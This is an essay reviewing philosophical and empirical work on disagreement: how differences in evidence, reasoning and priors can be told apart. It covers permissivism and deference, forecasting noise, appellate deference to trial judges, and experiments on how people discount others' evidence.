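Priors are a third possible source of disagreement. Some differences in priors come from old evidence, but two people could have different priors even with no evidence.

Christensen's two doctors, who are 65% and 35% confident in the simpler Theory A, may be an example of a difference in reasoning. Suppose they agree that the symptoms are twice as probable on Theory B as on Theory A. The first doctor must then have started out 79% confident in Theory A and the second 52% confident. They have the same evidence and agree about its strength, but they disagree about how much simplicity counts in a theory's favour.

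Cowen and Hanson describe a range of views about differences in priors. At one extreme, rational people must have the same prior, and at the other, any prior is rational. On views in between, some differences are rational and others aren't.

Judges face a practical version of this problem. They may disagree about whether a statute banning vehicles from a park covers bicycles because they use different methods to interpret statutes. According to Houghton, the legal scholars William Baude and Ryan Doerfler think a judge should give much more weight to "methodological friends", who interpret law as she does, than to "foes", who don't. A friend's disagreement suggests that the judge's own method may support a different answer in this case, whereas she already knew that foes would disagree.

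Houghton objects that a judge who dismisses her foes relies on the method they dispute, which violates Independence, and that nobody would accept such a narrow definition of a peer in science. Both sides have a point. If a judge was sure how a foe would vote, she learns nothing new about the case from his vote. But she should already have taken into account that able judges reject her method. And if a foe votes against the usual tendency of his method, his vote is new evidence, and may be stronger than a friend's.

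### Whether evidence supports only one opinion

According to the uniqueness thesis, a given body of evidence supports only one fully rational attitude to a claim, while permissivists hold that it sometimes supports more than one. Thorstad's *Permissive metaepistemology* gives the example of glancing up at a slightly grey sky. A credence of 0.6 that it will rain would be too high and 0.05 too low, but a permissivist doubts that the glance could make exactly 0.2 the only rational credence.

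Greco and Hedden set out two arguments for permissivism. The first is that jurors and paleontologists often seem to disagree reasonably. The second is that there seems to be no single right way to weigh simplicity, explanatory power and other virtues of a theory when they conflict. *A New Argument for Uniqueness about Evidential Support* notes that permissivists also point out that they need only one genuine example, because uniqueness has to hold in every case.

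Defenders of uniqueness can reply that jurors have different background experience and so different evidence. They can also say that someone can be reasonable by ordinary standards without being perfectly rational. When virtues conflict, there may be one right way to weigh them even if it is indeterminate which way that is. Or the right response for everyone with the same evidence may be a range of credences, such as 0.1 to 0.3.

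Douven (2009) notes that several philosophers, like Feldman, have used uniqueness to argue that you can't rationally keep a belief when a peer with the same evidence disagrees. If permissivism is true, this argument fails, because both of you may have responded well to the evidence. In *Permission to Believe*, Schoenfield (2014) argues that permissivism also removes some of the worry people feel when they learn that a belief came from their school or community.

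But permissivists don't have to stick to their credences when others disagree. Thorstad notes that several credences might be rational until people discover that they disagree, and only one afterwards. Permissivism also makes no difference when people disagree about the total of a restaurant bill, since everyone agrees that the bill supports only one total.

### What permissivism means for deference

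Greco and Hedden argue that permissivism doesn't fit with deference. They think we call other people's beliefs rational partly to mark whose opinions to adopt. So if you judge that someone's belief is rational, and you have no relevant evidence that she lacks, you should adopt it. But if permissivism is true, two people with the same evidence could rationally have credences of 0.4 and 0.6, and you can't adopt both.

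They also argue that a permissivist would have no good reason to adopt the opinion of someone with different standards, even if that person had more evidence. Suppose Ana starts with a credence of 0.5 that an urn is mostly red and Carla starts at 0.2, and both priors are rational. Carla has seen all of Ana's draws and more, and she now reports 0.80. Her odds have risen from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16, so she must have seen four more reds than whites. The same evidence would take Ana's odds from 1:1 to 16:1, or a credence of 0.94. If Ana adopts 0.80, she takes on Carla's prior as well as her evidence.

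Some permissivists, including Schoenfield, reply that you should defer only to people who share your standards. Greco and Hedden object that you would then treat rational people with other standards just like irrational people. Their objection overstates the problem, because Ana can learn a lot from Carla if she knows Carla's prior and corrects for it.

In *Deference and Uniqueness*, Meacham objects that Greco and Hedden's principle requires people to believe whatever they think it is permissible to believe. If you have to bet on a fair coin, you may choose either heads or tails, but you aren't required to choose both. Meacham proposes that you should believe what you think someone else is required to believe if her situation is the same as yours or strictly better in every respect that matters. This leaves open whether her standards matter as well as her evidence. Thorstad makes a similar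 reply. If two men are drowning and you can save only one, saving either is morally permissible, but you aren't required to save both.

These replies answer the charge of inconsistency. A permissivist still has to know more about an adviser before copying her exact credence, but this matters much less when the adviser has a lot of evidence. If Carla and Ana had both seen the same draws, with ten more reds than whites, Carla's credence would be 0.996 and Ana's would be 0.999.

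Permissivism may also explain less disagreement than it seems to. *Epistemic permissiveness and the problem of philosophical disagreement* argues that permissivism struggles to account for the scale and scope of disputes in philosophy, many of which have more than two sides. The more incompatible views one body of evidence is supposed to permit, the less plausible it is that all of them are fully rational.

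### Signs people can use

People who disagree need to know whether to compare what they have seen or go back over their reasoning, but they don't usually need to decide whether a skill counts as evidence.

The most direct test is to share all the evidence and see whether the disagreement ends. If Dr Cole accepts Dr Shah's diagnosis once she shows him a scan he hadn't seen, they had different evidence. But if he changes his mind because he notices that he misread a line in the file, the problem was his reasoning.

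If the gap doesn't close, they can go through the evidence item by item and say how much each item changes their credence. Suppose Cole thinks a blood test multiplies the odds of a clot by 9 and Shah thinks it multiplies them by 3. They disagree about what the test shows, and can look up how often patients with and without clots test positive. If they agree about every item and their credences still differ, they must have started from different priors.

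This test fails when people can't lay out all their evidence, such as when it comes from a trained eye or an insight that nobody can put into words. It can also mislead people who exchange only their conclusions. In an experiment in *Diverging Opinions* (Andreoni and Mylovanov, 2012), people still disagreed after receiving enough information to reach agreement. They gave too little weight to information they had to infer from other people's actions, but not to information they saw directly. People who still disagree after exchanging conclusions might therefore agree if they saw each other's evidence.

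It also helps to ask whether the other person has seen what you have seen. If Shah already knew about the blood test, Cole can't use it as a reason to discount her opinion. If she didn't, he can tell her and see whether she changes her mind. But she may have seen the result and forgotten it. The question covers only what Cole thinks to mention, so he also has to ask what she has seen that he hasn't.

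People can find out who reasons better by comparing how they perform with the same information. Cole and Shah, for example, could both read old files for patients whose diagnosis is now certain. If one does better, that person is the better judge of such files. If they do equally well but one is more often right on the ward, that person probably gets more information there.

The test has to include many files. If Shah is right about 80% of such files and Cole about 70%, Cole will do at least as well as Shah roughly three times in ten on a test of 20 files, but only about once in a hundred on a test of 200. The test also can't separate reasoning from skill built up from old evidence, since the scans a radiologist has already seen help her read new ones. And it can't be used in philosophy, where there are no files with known answers.

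### Bias, information and noise

Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, developed a statistical way to separate the reasons why some forecasters do better than others. Their model divides the sources of error into three:

- Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low.
- Partial information is the part of what would settle the question that the forecaster actually picks up.
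- Noise is variation in her forecasts that has nothing to do with what happens.

In their example, someone tosses a fair coin twice, and forecasters give the probability of two heads. Someone who sees neither toss should always say 0.25. Someone who sees the first toss should say 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails, so her forecasts vary only because she has information. If she wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time, she says 0.6 or 0. Her forecasts then average 0.3 instead of 0.25, so they are biased. Another forecaster sees an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. She also says 0.5 or 0, but her forecasts are unrelated to the result, so their variation is pure noise.

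Nobody can tell from one forecast whether a figure of 0.5 reflects information or noise. Over many questions, information makes forecasts vary with the outcomes, noise makes them vary independently of the outcomes, and bias shifts their average.

The model treats each event as depending on the sum of many signals, Z\*. The event happens if Z\* is above zero. A forecaster's reading of the signals is another number, Z. Then

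bias = average of Z − average of Z\*

information = covariance of Z and Z\*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z\*

Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The scale sets the variance of Z\* to 1, so information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 is complete knowledge. The model assumes that both quantities follow a bell curve and that forecasters don't notice their own bias and noise. If they noticed and corrected for them, their forecasts would look exactly like those of unbiased people with less information.

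Satopää and colleagues applied the model to forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, part of a series of geopolitical tournaments that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The tournaments had over 20,000 forecasters and a million forecasts, according to Satopää's slides, also titled *Bias, Information, Noise* (2023). One question was whether Serbia would become a candidate for European Union membership by the end of 2011.

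The main analysis used forecasts made 30 days before each question closed, with 87 to 191 questions in each comparison. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower scores are better. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Some forecasters had training in probability, and some worked in teams. After each year, the project put the top 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into teams of their own.

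The table shows how much each component reduced the Brier score, as a percentage of the comparison group's score. The effects interact, so the researchers averaged each effect over every order in which the components could change.

| Comparison | Less bias | More information | Less noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained individuals against untrained individuals | 0.8% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Trained teams against trained individuals | 6.0% | 3.8% | 8.1% |
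| Superforecasters against trained teams | 10.0% | 6.4% | 16.9% |
| Superforecasters against untrained individuals | 15.0% | 8.1% | 23.5% |

The largest gain in every comparison came from reducing noise. The researchers also estimated that removing all noise would cut the comparison groups' Brier scores by about 50%, and that removing bias and supplying complete information would each cut them by about 25%.

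So a large part of these forecasters' inaccuracy came from errors that followed no pattern. But the estimates are averages for whole groups, so they don't show that half of any particular disagreement was noise, and the model can't show why two particular people differ. Superforecasters were also bound to look less noisy, since the project chose them for their consistently good scores.

The model's categories don't quite match evidence and reasoning either. Its "information" includes skill at finding and interpreting clues, so a radiologist's skill at reading scans would count as information. Noise is closer to bad reasoning, but it also includes errors in turning a hunch into a number.

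The source of a disagreement still affects how to combine opinions. In *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) found that simple averaging improves forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise, while prediction markets and more complex methods also reduce bias and make better use of information. Taking the midpoint is therefore sensible when two forecasters differ only because of noise.

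### Why appeal courts defer to trial judges

US appeal courts decide questions of law afresh but defer to the trial judge's findings of fact. They may overturn a finding only if it is "clearly erroneous", meaning that all the evidence leaves them with a "definite and firm conviction" that the judge made a mistake.

The usual reason for appeal judges to defer to the trial judge on questions of fact is that the trial judge saw the witnesses. The appeal judges have only a transcript, which leaves out tone of voice and demeanour, so the trial judge is a "database expert", someone to defer to because they have more evidence. On a question of law, both courts can read the same statutes and past cases, so the trial judge has no such advantage.

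Both parts of this rationale came up in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Anderson v. City of Bessemer City, North Carolina* (1985). In 1975, a committee of four men and one woman chose a recreation director for the city. The men voted for a young man who had just finished a physical education degree. The woman, Mrs Boone, voted for Phyllis Anderson, a schoolteacher and the only woman to apply. Anderson sued, and the trial judge found that the committee had rejected her because of her sex. One reason for this finding was that she was the only applicant the committee had asked whether a spouse approved.

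Mrs Boone testified that the other candidates hadn't faced such questions, but also that she had remarked to the man who got the job that his new bride wouldn't mind. The trial judge took the remark as a joke. The appeal court read the transcript, took it as a real question and reversed the decision. The Supreme Court sided with the trial judge, pointing out that Mrs Boone's tone, which the appeal judges couldn't have heard, might have made it obvious that she was joking.

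The trial judge had also found that Anderson was the better candidate. That finding didn't depend on anyone's tone of voice, because nobody seriously disputed what the two candidates had done. The trial judge thought the job called for broad experience, while the appeal court thought it was mainly about athletics. The Supreme Court found both readings plausible, so it held that the trial judge's should stand. It said the same rule applies even when a finding rests on documents, which an appeal court can read just as well.

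Some appeal courts had previously held that they could judge documentary evidence afresh, which makes sense if the only reason to defer is that the trial judge saw the witnesses. *Review of Findings of Fact Based on Documentary Evidence* (Robins, 1985) describes this conflict between courts. Justice Blackmun agreed with the result in Anderson's case but declined to endorse the rule about documents, because the case didn't require the Court to decide it.

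The Supreme Court gave other reasons for deferring. Trial judges become expert at finding facts, which makes them analyst experts too. A second full review would take a great deal of work and probably add little accuracy. It would also be unfair to make the parties persuade three more judges after they had concentrated on persuading one.

The last two reasons don't bear on whether the trial judge was right, so an appeal judge can let the finding stand while privately thinking it mistaken. Greco and Hedden distinguish adopting someone's belief from letting it govern a group's decision, and when the evidence is documents, the rule requires only the second. Even when a finding relied on a witness, an appeal court may reject it if a document contradicts her or her story makes no sense.

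Judges on the same appeal panel, by contrast, have the same record and the same arguments. Stein's *Law and the Epistemology of Disagreements* treats them as peers whose dissent should lower one another's confidence. Under US law, two judges out of three can uphold a conviction despite a violation of the defendant's rights if they find the violation "harmless beyond a reasonable doubt". Stein argues that the third judge's dissent is itself a reason for doubt. If the judges start at even odds, reach their views independently and are each right 80% of the time, the majority is 80% likely to be right after a two-to-one vote, compared with 98% after a unanimous one.

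## Whether people give other people's evidence its due

Appeal judges defer to a trial judge because a rule requires it, but outside court people decide for themselves how much weight to give what someone else has seen. Economists and psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly in tasks where the experimenter knows the right answer. The results can be hard to interpret, because someone who gives little weight to another person's opinion may be ignoring good evidence or may reasonably doubt that person's reasoning. Only some experiments make it possible to tell which.

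### Two strangers and an urn

Conlon, Mani and colleagues (2026), in *Not Learning from Others*, designed a task that leaves almost no room for such doubts. Participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, knowing that every number from 4 to 16 was equally likely. Before their final guess they could learn about two sets of draws, each of one, five or nine balls, with each ball put back after it was drawn. Participants earned more for closer guesses.

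The first experiment took place in Chennai, India, with 500 adults who averaged just under eight years of schooling. In one round, each person made both sets of draws alone. In another, two strangers each made one set privately, talked face to face for as long as they liked and agreed on a joint guess. Each then made a final guess in private. The experimenters picked one guess at random and paid both partners equally for its accuracy, up to 105 rupees each, no matter who had made it. Typical daily earnings in the group were about 350 rupees, so both partners had good reason to share what they knew and use what they heard.

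By the rule for combining separate evidence, it makes no difference who drew which balls. The researchers measured how far the final guess moved for each red ball in excess of the whites in the second set of draws. It moved by 0.52 of a ball when participants had drawn that set themselves and by 0.24 when their partner had, 54% less. A perfect reasoner trying to earn as much as possible would have moved by about 0.72, so participants gave too little weight to their own draws and much too little to their partner's. An extra draw of their own raised their expected earnings by 3.31 rupees, while an extra draw by their partner raised them by 0.57.

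Poor communication could explain part of this. The conversations lasted 48 seconds on average, and in about one in six the partners shared no information. So in another round the experimenter told each participant exactly what their partner had drawn, for example three red balls and two white. Participants then guessed before talking. They responded 87% less to their partner's draws than to their own, and the researchers could not rule out that they ignored their partner's draws completely. After the partners had also talked, they responded 46% less.

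The order of the draws can't explain the gap either. People who drew both sets themselves gave somewhat more weight to the second, and the partner's draws always came second.

### Whether doubts about the partner could justify it

Participants in that round heard a list of balls, and a red ball is the same evidence whoever draws it from the urn. They could do the whole calculation themselves, so they did not have to trust their partner's arithmetic, memory or judgement.

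In another round, Conlon and colleagues had the experimenter report the partner's guess and the number of draws behind it, instead of the draws themselves. Participants responded 85% less to this information than to their own draws. They neglected the partner's draws just as much when told them directly, so the neglect can be explained without the reasonable doubt that the partner might have guessed badly. Such doubt may still have an effect, but participants responded so little to the draws themselves that it could hardly have reduced their response further.

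A participant might still doubt that the report was true, but only strong doubt would justify giving it as little weight as participants did. The researchers fitted a model to the guesses that raises the likelihood ratio of each set of draws to some power, which would be 1 for a perfect reasoner. After a discussion, the power for the partner's draws was about 0.4. For one red ball from the urn that is either two-thirds or one-third red, this turns a ratio of 2 into 1.3. Ana would be right to treat Ben's report that way only if she thought there was nearly a 60% chance that he was naming a colour at random.

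The second experiment removed this doubt by having both partners, in one round, sit in the same booth and watch each other draw. Participants still responded 41% less to the balls their partner drew than to their own, though Conlon and colleagues had expected equal weights in this round. The researchers again recruited adults in Chennai, but the pandemic stopped them at 292 of a planned 800.

The other rounds varied smaller details of the procedure. The gap was 53% when participants learned the partner's draws before making their own, 38% when the experimenter reported the partner's draws one ball at a time, and 43% when participants made no guess until they knew both sets. With so few people, chance could account for the last two gaps. Raising the stakes by half did not narrow the gap.

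| How participants learned the partner's draws | Experiment 1: 500 people, Chennai | Experiment 2: 292 people, Chennai | Experiment 3: 4,489 people, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| By talking to the partner | 54% | 87% | not tested |
| From an exact report | 87% | 58% | 17% |
| By watching the draws | not tested | 41% | 19% |
| By watching both sets of draws, with no action needed to produce their own | not tested | not tested | 4% |

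The table shows how much less participants adjusted their guesses in response to their partner's draws than to their own. The figures for the first two experiments vary a good deal. Talking looks better than an exact report in the first and worse in the second, so the percentages can't establish which way of learning works best in person. In every case, though, the partner's draws had less effect than the participant's own.

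### Why clicking a button matters

The third experiment had 4,489 participants in the UK and the US, recruited through the survey platform Prolific. They had about 15 years of education on average, nearly twice as much as the participants in Chennai. They clicked to draw balls from an animated urn, and half of them learned the partner's draws first. Their guesses responded 17% less to the partner's draws than to their own.

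The same gap appeared in the first guess, which participants made after seeing only one set of draws. Those who had seen a partner's draws moved less than those who had seen their own. So people treat the same balls as weaker evidence when somebody else drew them, and the gap isn't due only to clinging to an earlier view or difficulty combining two sources.

One group of 1,487 people did not click. They saw their own draws and their partner's in animations that were identical except for labels such as "Your first marble" or "Partner's first marble". The gap fell to 4%, which chance could explain. Using a more detailed model, the researchers still found a gap in this group, but a smaller one than among people who clicked. They conclude that doing something to get evidence is part of why people give it more weight, perhaps because the action holds their attention.

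Competition doesn't seem to explain the gap, which was no smaller when participants knew that their partner would not be guessing. Doubling the stakes didn't shrink it either. Few people seem to discount the partner's draws deliberately. At the end, 77% said they had treated both sets of draws alike, but their guesses responded 15% less to the partner's draws than to their own.

The best remaining excuse for giving a partner's evidence less weight is memory, since it is reasonable to rely less on evidence that you remember less well. Sixty percent of participants could recall their own last set of draws exactly, compared with 55% for their partner's. But those who recalled both sets perfectly still gave the partner's draws 9% less weight than their own. This is only weak evidence, because chance alone could produce a gap this large about one time in 17, and people with good memories may differ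 in other ways.

The online gap is much smaller than the gaps in Chennai, and nobody knows why. Online participants never met their partner, and clicking may be a less vivid way to get evidence than putting a hand in an urn. Schooling doesn't seem to explain the difference, since less educated participants did not show a larger gap within any of the experiments. The task is artificial, with at most half a day's pay at stake, so the percentages may not carry over to larger decisions.

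### Husbands and wives

The same team gave the urn task to 400 married couples in Chennai for *Learning in the Household* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026). Husbands' guesses responded 46% less to their wives' draws than to their own. Wives' guesses responded only 10% less to their husbands' draws than to their own, a gap that chance could explain.

Husbands and wives did equally well when they played alone, and in 48% of couples the wife did better. On average, husbands correctly predicted that their wives would earn as much as they did, while wives wrongly expected their husbands to do better. So husbands' opinion of their wives' reasoning could not justify discounting their wives' evidence.

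The 46% is an average over several kinds of round, including some in which the husband heard only his wife's guess and might have doubted her reasoning. When the experimenter told him exactly what she had drawn, so that he did not need to trust her at all, the gap was 83%. An extra draw by his wife raised a husband's expected earnings by 85% less than an extra draw of his own did.

Among the strangers in the first experiment, men and women both discounted their partner's draws by about half. Husbands treated their wives' draws much as men treated strangers' draws, but wives gave their husbands' draws more weight than women gave strangers' draws, including those of male strangers. Conlon and colleagues suggest that a norm of wives deferring to husbands may explain this. If so, the norm happened to bring wives close to the correct policy, which was to weight both sets of draws equally. The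 same deference would mislead a wife whose husband had misread evidence they had both seen.

When couples had to agree on a joint guess, they gave both spouses' draws about equal weight. They still did not share everything, since the joint guess responded more to both sets of draws when the experimenter reported them. Only half of the participants repeated the joint guess when they guessed again in private.

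Couples also seem to confuse having evidence with being good at using it. After a discussion, both spouses gave more weight to the draws of whichever spouse was better at the task, based on tests of numeracy, memory and understanding and on how well each had guessed alone. But skill doesn't affect which balls a spouse draws, and the more skilled spouse can do the calculations for both. In Hall's terms, the couples treated a database expert as though she had to be an analyst expert too. The pattern was weaker when the experimenter had reported the draws, so part of it may be that more skilled spouses describe their draws more clearly.

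In a separate study described by UCLA Anderson Review, husbands' estimates of a certain rank barely changed over the following year unless a researcher had told them the correct one in person, even when their wives had been told. Wives did learn from what their husbands had heard. The husbands' result is harder to interpret than the urn task, because a wife may not have passed the fact on, and a husband may reasonably wonder whether she remembered it correctly.

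### Following other people's choices

People often see others' choices but not the evidence behind them. Economists study this with laboratory games like the urn example of an information cascade, in which each player sees the earlier players' guesses but not their private signals, such as the balls they drew.

Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined data from 13 such experiments and counted how often each signal was wrong after each particular run of earlier guesses. A player who wants to be right should go against her signal whenever it is wrong more than half the time, meaning the odds against it are better than 1 to 1. The average player did so only when the odds were better than 2 to 1. In situations where players should have followed the others, most choices were mistaken. An earlier version of the paper reports that players in those situations earned 53%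 of what they could have earned, hardly more than if they had chosen at random.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in a comment also titled *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, showed that Weizsäcker's method exaggerates the mistake. He estimated the odds from how often signals were wrong in the data, but the players knew how reliable their signals really were. Suppose a signal is wrong 40% of the time in some situation, so players should follow it. If that situation comes up only 11 times, there is about a one in four chance that the signal will be wrong in six or more of them, and everyone who sensibly followed it will then be counted as having made an error.

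Ziegelmeyer and colleagues repeated Weizsäcker's analysis with the true reliabilities, on 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, most of them from the same experiments. Two of his findings held in a milder form. Players still went against their own signal too seldom, but the odds they needed to do so were about 1.6 to 1. When following others was the better choice, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 44% in Weizsäcker's analysis, and earned 87% of what they could have. When following their own signal was better, they did so 92% of the time and earned 93% of what they could have. These losses were smaller than he had thought. In a separate experiment with almost 20,000 decisions, the same three researchers found hardly any bias towards the player's own signal.

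None of these games separates evidence from reasoning. A player who hears that someone guessed "red" has to infer what that person drew, and the inference depends on how sensibly the person was playing. Weizsäcker's odds already allow for the mistakes other players made, so those mistakes can't justify ignoring the odds. But a player doesn't know how common the mistakes are. If she overestimates them, she will need a longer run of guesses before she gives up her own signal, and she will have misjudged other people's reasoning rather than neglected their evidence.

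Players may also follow their own signal out of generosity, because later players can then infer from the guess what they drew. Conlon and colleagues list this altruism among the possible explanations for earlier results, along with mistrust of others' ability, careless choices and overconfidence. They argue that none of these can explain their own results, because their participants learned which balls had been drawn and didn't have to infer them from guesses. They also reanalysed an online cascade game from 2005 in which players could see earlier players' signals as well as their choices. Players still leaned towards their own signal, but it always came last, so they may have given more weight to the most recent information.

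People could also make the opposite mistake, counting every guess in a cascade as separate evidence when only the first few reveal what anyone drew. Economists call this neglect of redundant information, and it would make people follow others far too readily. Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues compared this explanation with overconfidence in a 2021 experiment, which Conlon and colleagues cite as support for overconfidence. That fits the combined data, since people whose only mistake was neglecting redundancy would not hesitate to contradict their own signal. Some people may make both mistakes, which would partly cancel out.

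### Taking advice

In studies of advice-taking, people usually make an estimate, learn somebody else's, and then give a final answer. Psychologists measure the weight people give the advice by how far they move toward the adviser's estimate, as a fraction of the distance between the two estimates. Someone who first dates an event to 1800, hears 1850 and settles on 1815 has given the advice a weight of 0.3. In their 2000 paper *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Ilan Yaniv and Eli Kleinberger measured this weight in three studies and how much people would pay for advice in a fourth. People gave advice less weight than their own opinion. They also quickly judged how reliable an adviser was, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

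The cost of favouring yourself is smaller than it may seem. Suppose that your errors and the adviser's are equally large on average and unrelated to each other. If you give the advice a weight of w, your mean squared error becomes

(1 − w)² + w²

times what it would have been without advice. With a weight of 0.5 you halve the error, and with 0.3 you still cut it to 0.58. Ignoring the adviser is the expensive mistake.

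Advice-taking studies don't separate evidence from reasoning, because an estimate combines what the adviser knows with how well she used it. The low average weight people give to advice may also have a good rational explanation. You know whether you remember a date or guessed it, but you usually can't tell which the adviser did. A person who learned the date at school should ignore a stranger's figure, and one who has no idea should adopt it. If someone is sure of her own answer in seven cases out of ten and adopts the adviser's in the other three, her average weight on advice is 0.3, though she may have been right to respond as she did each time.

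This explanation accounts for only part of the discount. When experimenters pair people at random, about as many people should know more than their adviser as know less, so an average weight on advice well below a half means that many people overrate what they know. The urn experiments also give reason to think that part of the discount has nothing to do with knowledge, since it persists when both people can see exactly how much each other's evidence is worth.

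### Not noticing that something is missing

In all these experiments, people were told that somebody else had evidence, or at least an opinion. In ordinary life, people often don't suspect that there is anything more to know. A driver who honks at a car waiting at a stop sign may not have seen the woman pushing a pram across the road. The driver in front is a database expert on the junction, but the driver behind doesn't realise that he is missing any evidence.

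In *The illusion of information adequacy*, Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher (2024) gave 1,261 people in the US an article about an invented school whose water supply was running out, and asked whether it should merge with another school. A control group of 252 read three arguments for merging, three for staying separate and one neutral fact. The others read the neutral fact and either the arguments for merging or the arguments for staying separate.

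People who had read half the arguments thought their information was as adequate as the control group did, and felt just as competent to decide. They were also more confident, scoring 71 out of 100 compared with the control group's 65. About 88% of those who had read the case for merging recommended it, compared with 55% of the control group and about 23% of those who had read the case against.

The design separates the effect of evidence from that of reasoning very well. The researchers assigned the articles at random, so the groups should have reasoned equally well on average, and the gap of 65 percentage points between them came from what they had read. The gap closed when the researchers gave half of the people who had read one-sided articles the missing arguments. These readers then recommended merging about as often as the control group. Gehlbach and colleagues had predicted that people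 would stick to their first view, and most did, but enough changed their minds to remove the difference between the groups.

Some of what the participants did was reasonable. Three arguments that all point the same way should make you more confident than six that are evenly split, just as three red balls support a higher credence than three red and three white. The participants also had no warning that half of the case was missing. The researchers accept this limitation, though they think people seldom get such a warning in ordinary life either. A reader might have wondered why an article about a hard choice gave arguments on only one side.

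The participants' mistake shows in their estimate that about two-thirds of people would choose as they had. For someone who had read the case for merging and recommended it, that estimate was too low for people who had read the same article and far too high for people who had read the other one. People who expect most others to agree with them will be surprised by a dissenter. Naive realism is psychologists' term for people's assumption that they see things as they really are, and people who assume this may decide that someone who disagrees is biased or can't think straight. People who believe they have all the facts are likely to reach that conclusion too soon, and to argue about the other person's reasoning when they should ask what that person has read.

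Gehlbach and colleagues chose an unfamiliar topic, on which nobody had a view to defend. They contrast their result with a study of capital punishment, in which people with strong opinions did not move closer to agreement after reading the same mixed evidence. So sharing evidence may do less to resolve a long-standing dispute than it did to resolve disagreement about the school.

### Children and the person who looked in the box

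Before children can weigh other people's evidence, they have to decide whose word to take. Developmental psychologists distinguish two kinds of clue to what somebody knows. Situational cues concern one occasion, such as whether a person has looked inside a box. Person-specific cues, such as a record of being right, concern the person in general. *Do children interpret informants' confidence as person-specific or situational?* (Juteau, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2024) takes the term "person-specific" from Patricia Brosseau-Liard and Susan Birch, who examined in 2011 whether young children distinguish the two kinds of cue.

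The two kinds of cue, past accuracy and access to the evidence, can conflict. Brosseau-Liard, Cassels and Birch (2014), in *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, describe a test in which five-year-olds wanted to know what was in a box. They could ask someone who had been right before but had not looked inside, or someone who had been wrong before but had looked. They chose the one who had looked, despite that person's worse record. They were right to do so, just as a police officer is right to believe a child who saw the crash.

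In her 2012 thesis, *Variations in children's use of individuals' past accuracy*, Brosseau-Liard found that four- and five-year-olds relied more on people's past accuracy when learning something true of a whole category than when learning a fact about one particular thing. For the particular fact, they went by who had access to the information. Her earlier thesis, *Preschool children's interpretation of others' history of accuracy* (2008), reports that children of the same ages stopped preferring the previously more accurate person once they had evidence of what each person currently knew.

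Young children can also excuse a mistake that came from a lack of evidence. Nurmsoo and Robinson (2008), in *Children's trust in previously inaccurate informants who were well- or poorly- informed*, had 67 children aged three to five look for a hidden toy with a puppet's help. The children did not treat the puppet as unreliable if it had been wrong earlier because it had too little information. Adults have to make the same allowance when they compare track records.

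Juteau and colleagues tested whether children take a speaker's confidence as a sign of what she knows at that moment or of how knowledgeable she is in general. They showed 51 four- and five-year-olds videos of two women naming objects, one confidently and the other hesitantly. The women then named objects that the children had never seen, and for half of the children they first swapped manners. The children used the word from whichever woman now sounded confident in about 3.7 trials out of 5, where guessing would give 2.5, and how she had sounded before made almost no difference. The results for two- and three-year-olds were unclear. Confidence is a poor guide when it conflicts with a speaker's record of accuracy, and among the 96 children whom Brosseau-Liard and colleagues tested, the older ones were more likely than the younger ones to trust a hesitant person who had been right before.

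Young children do not always separate a person's character from whether that person has seen the evidence. *Informants' Traits Weigh Heavily in Young Children's Trust in Testimony*, a study of 81 children aged three to six and 26 adults, combined informants' traits, such as honesty, with whether they could see the thing in question. Traits counted heavily in the children's judgements of what the informants knew, although an honest person who hasn't looked knows no more than a dishonest one.

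The test with the box separates evidence from reasoning more clearly than most experiments with adults, and the children chose well, so there are few apparent mistakes that might have a rational explanation. But their task was easier, because they chose between two other people and had no evidence of their own to weigh against what they heard. The adults at the urn also seem to have understood that both sets of draws were equally good, since most said they had treated them alike, but they went wrong when one of the sets was their own.
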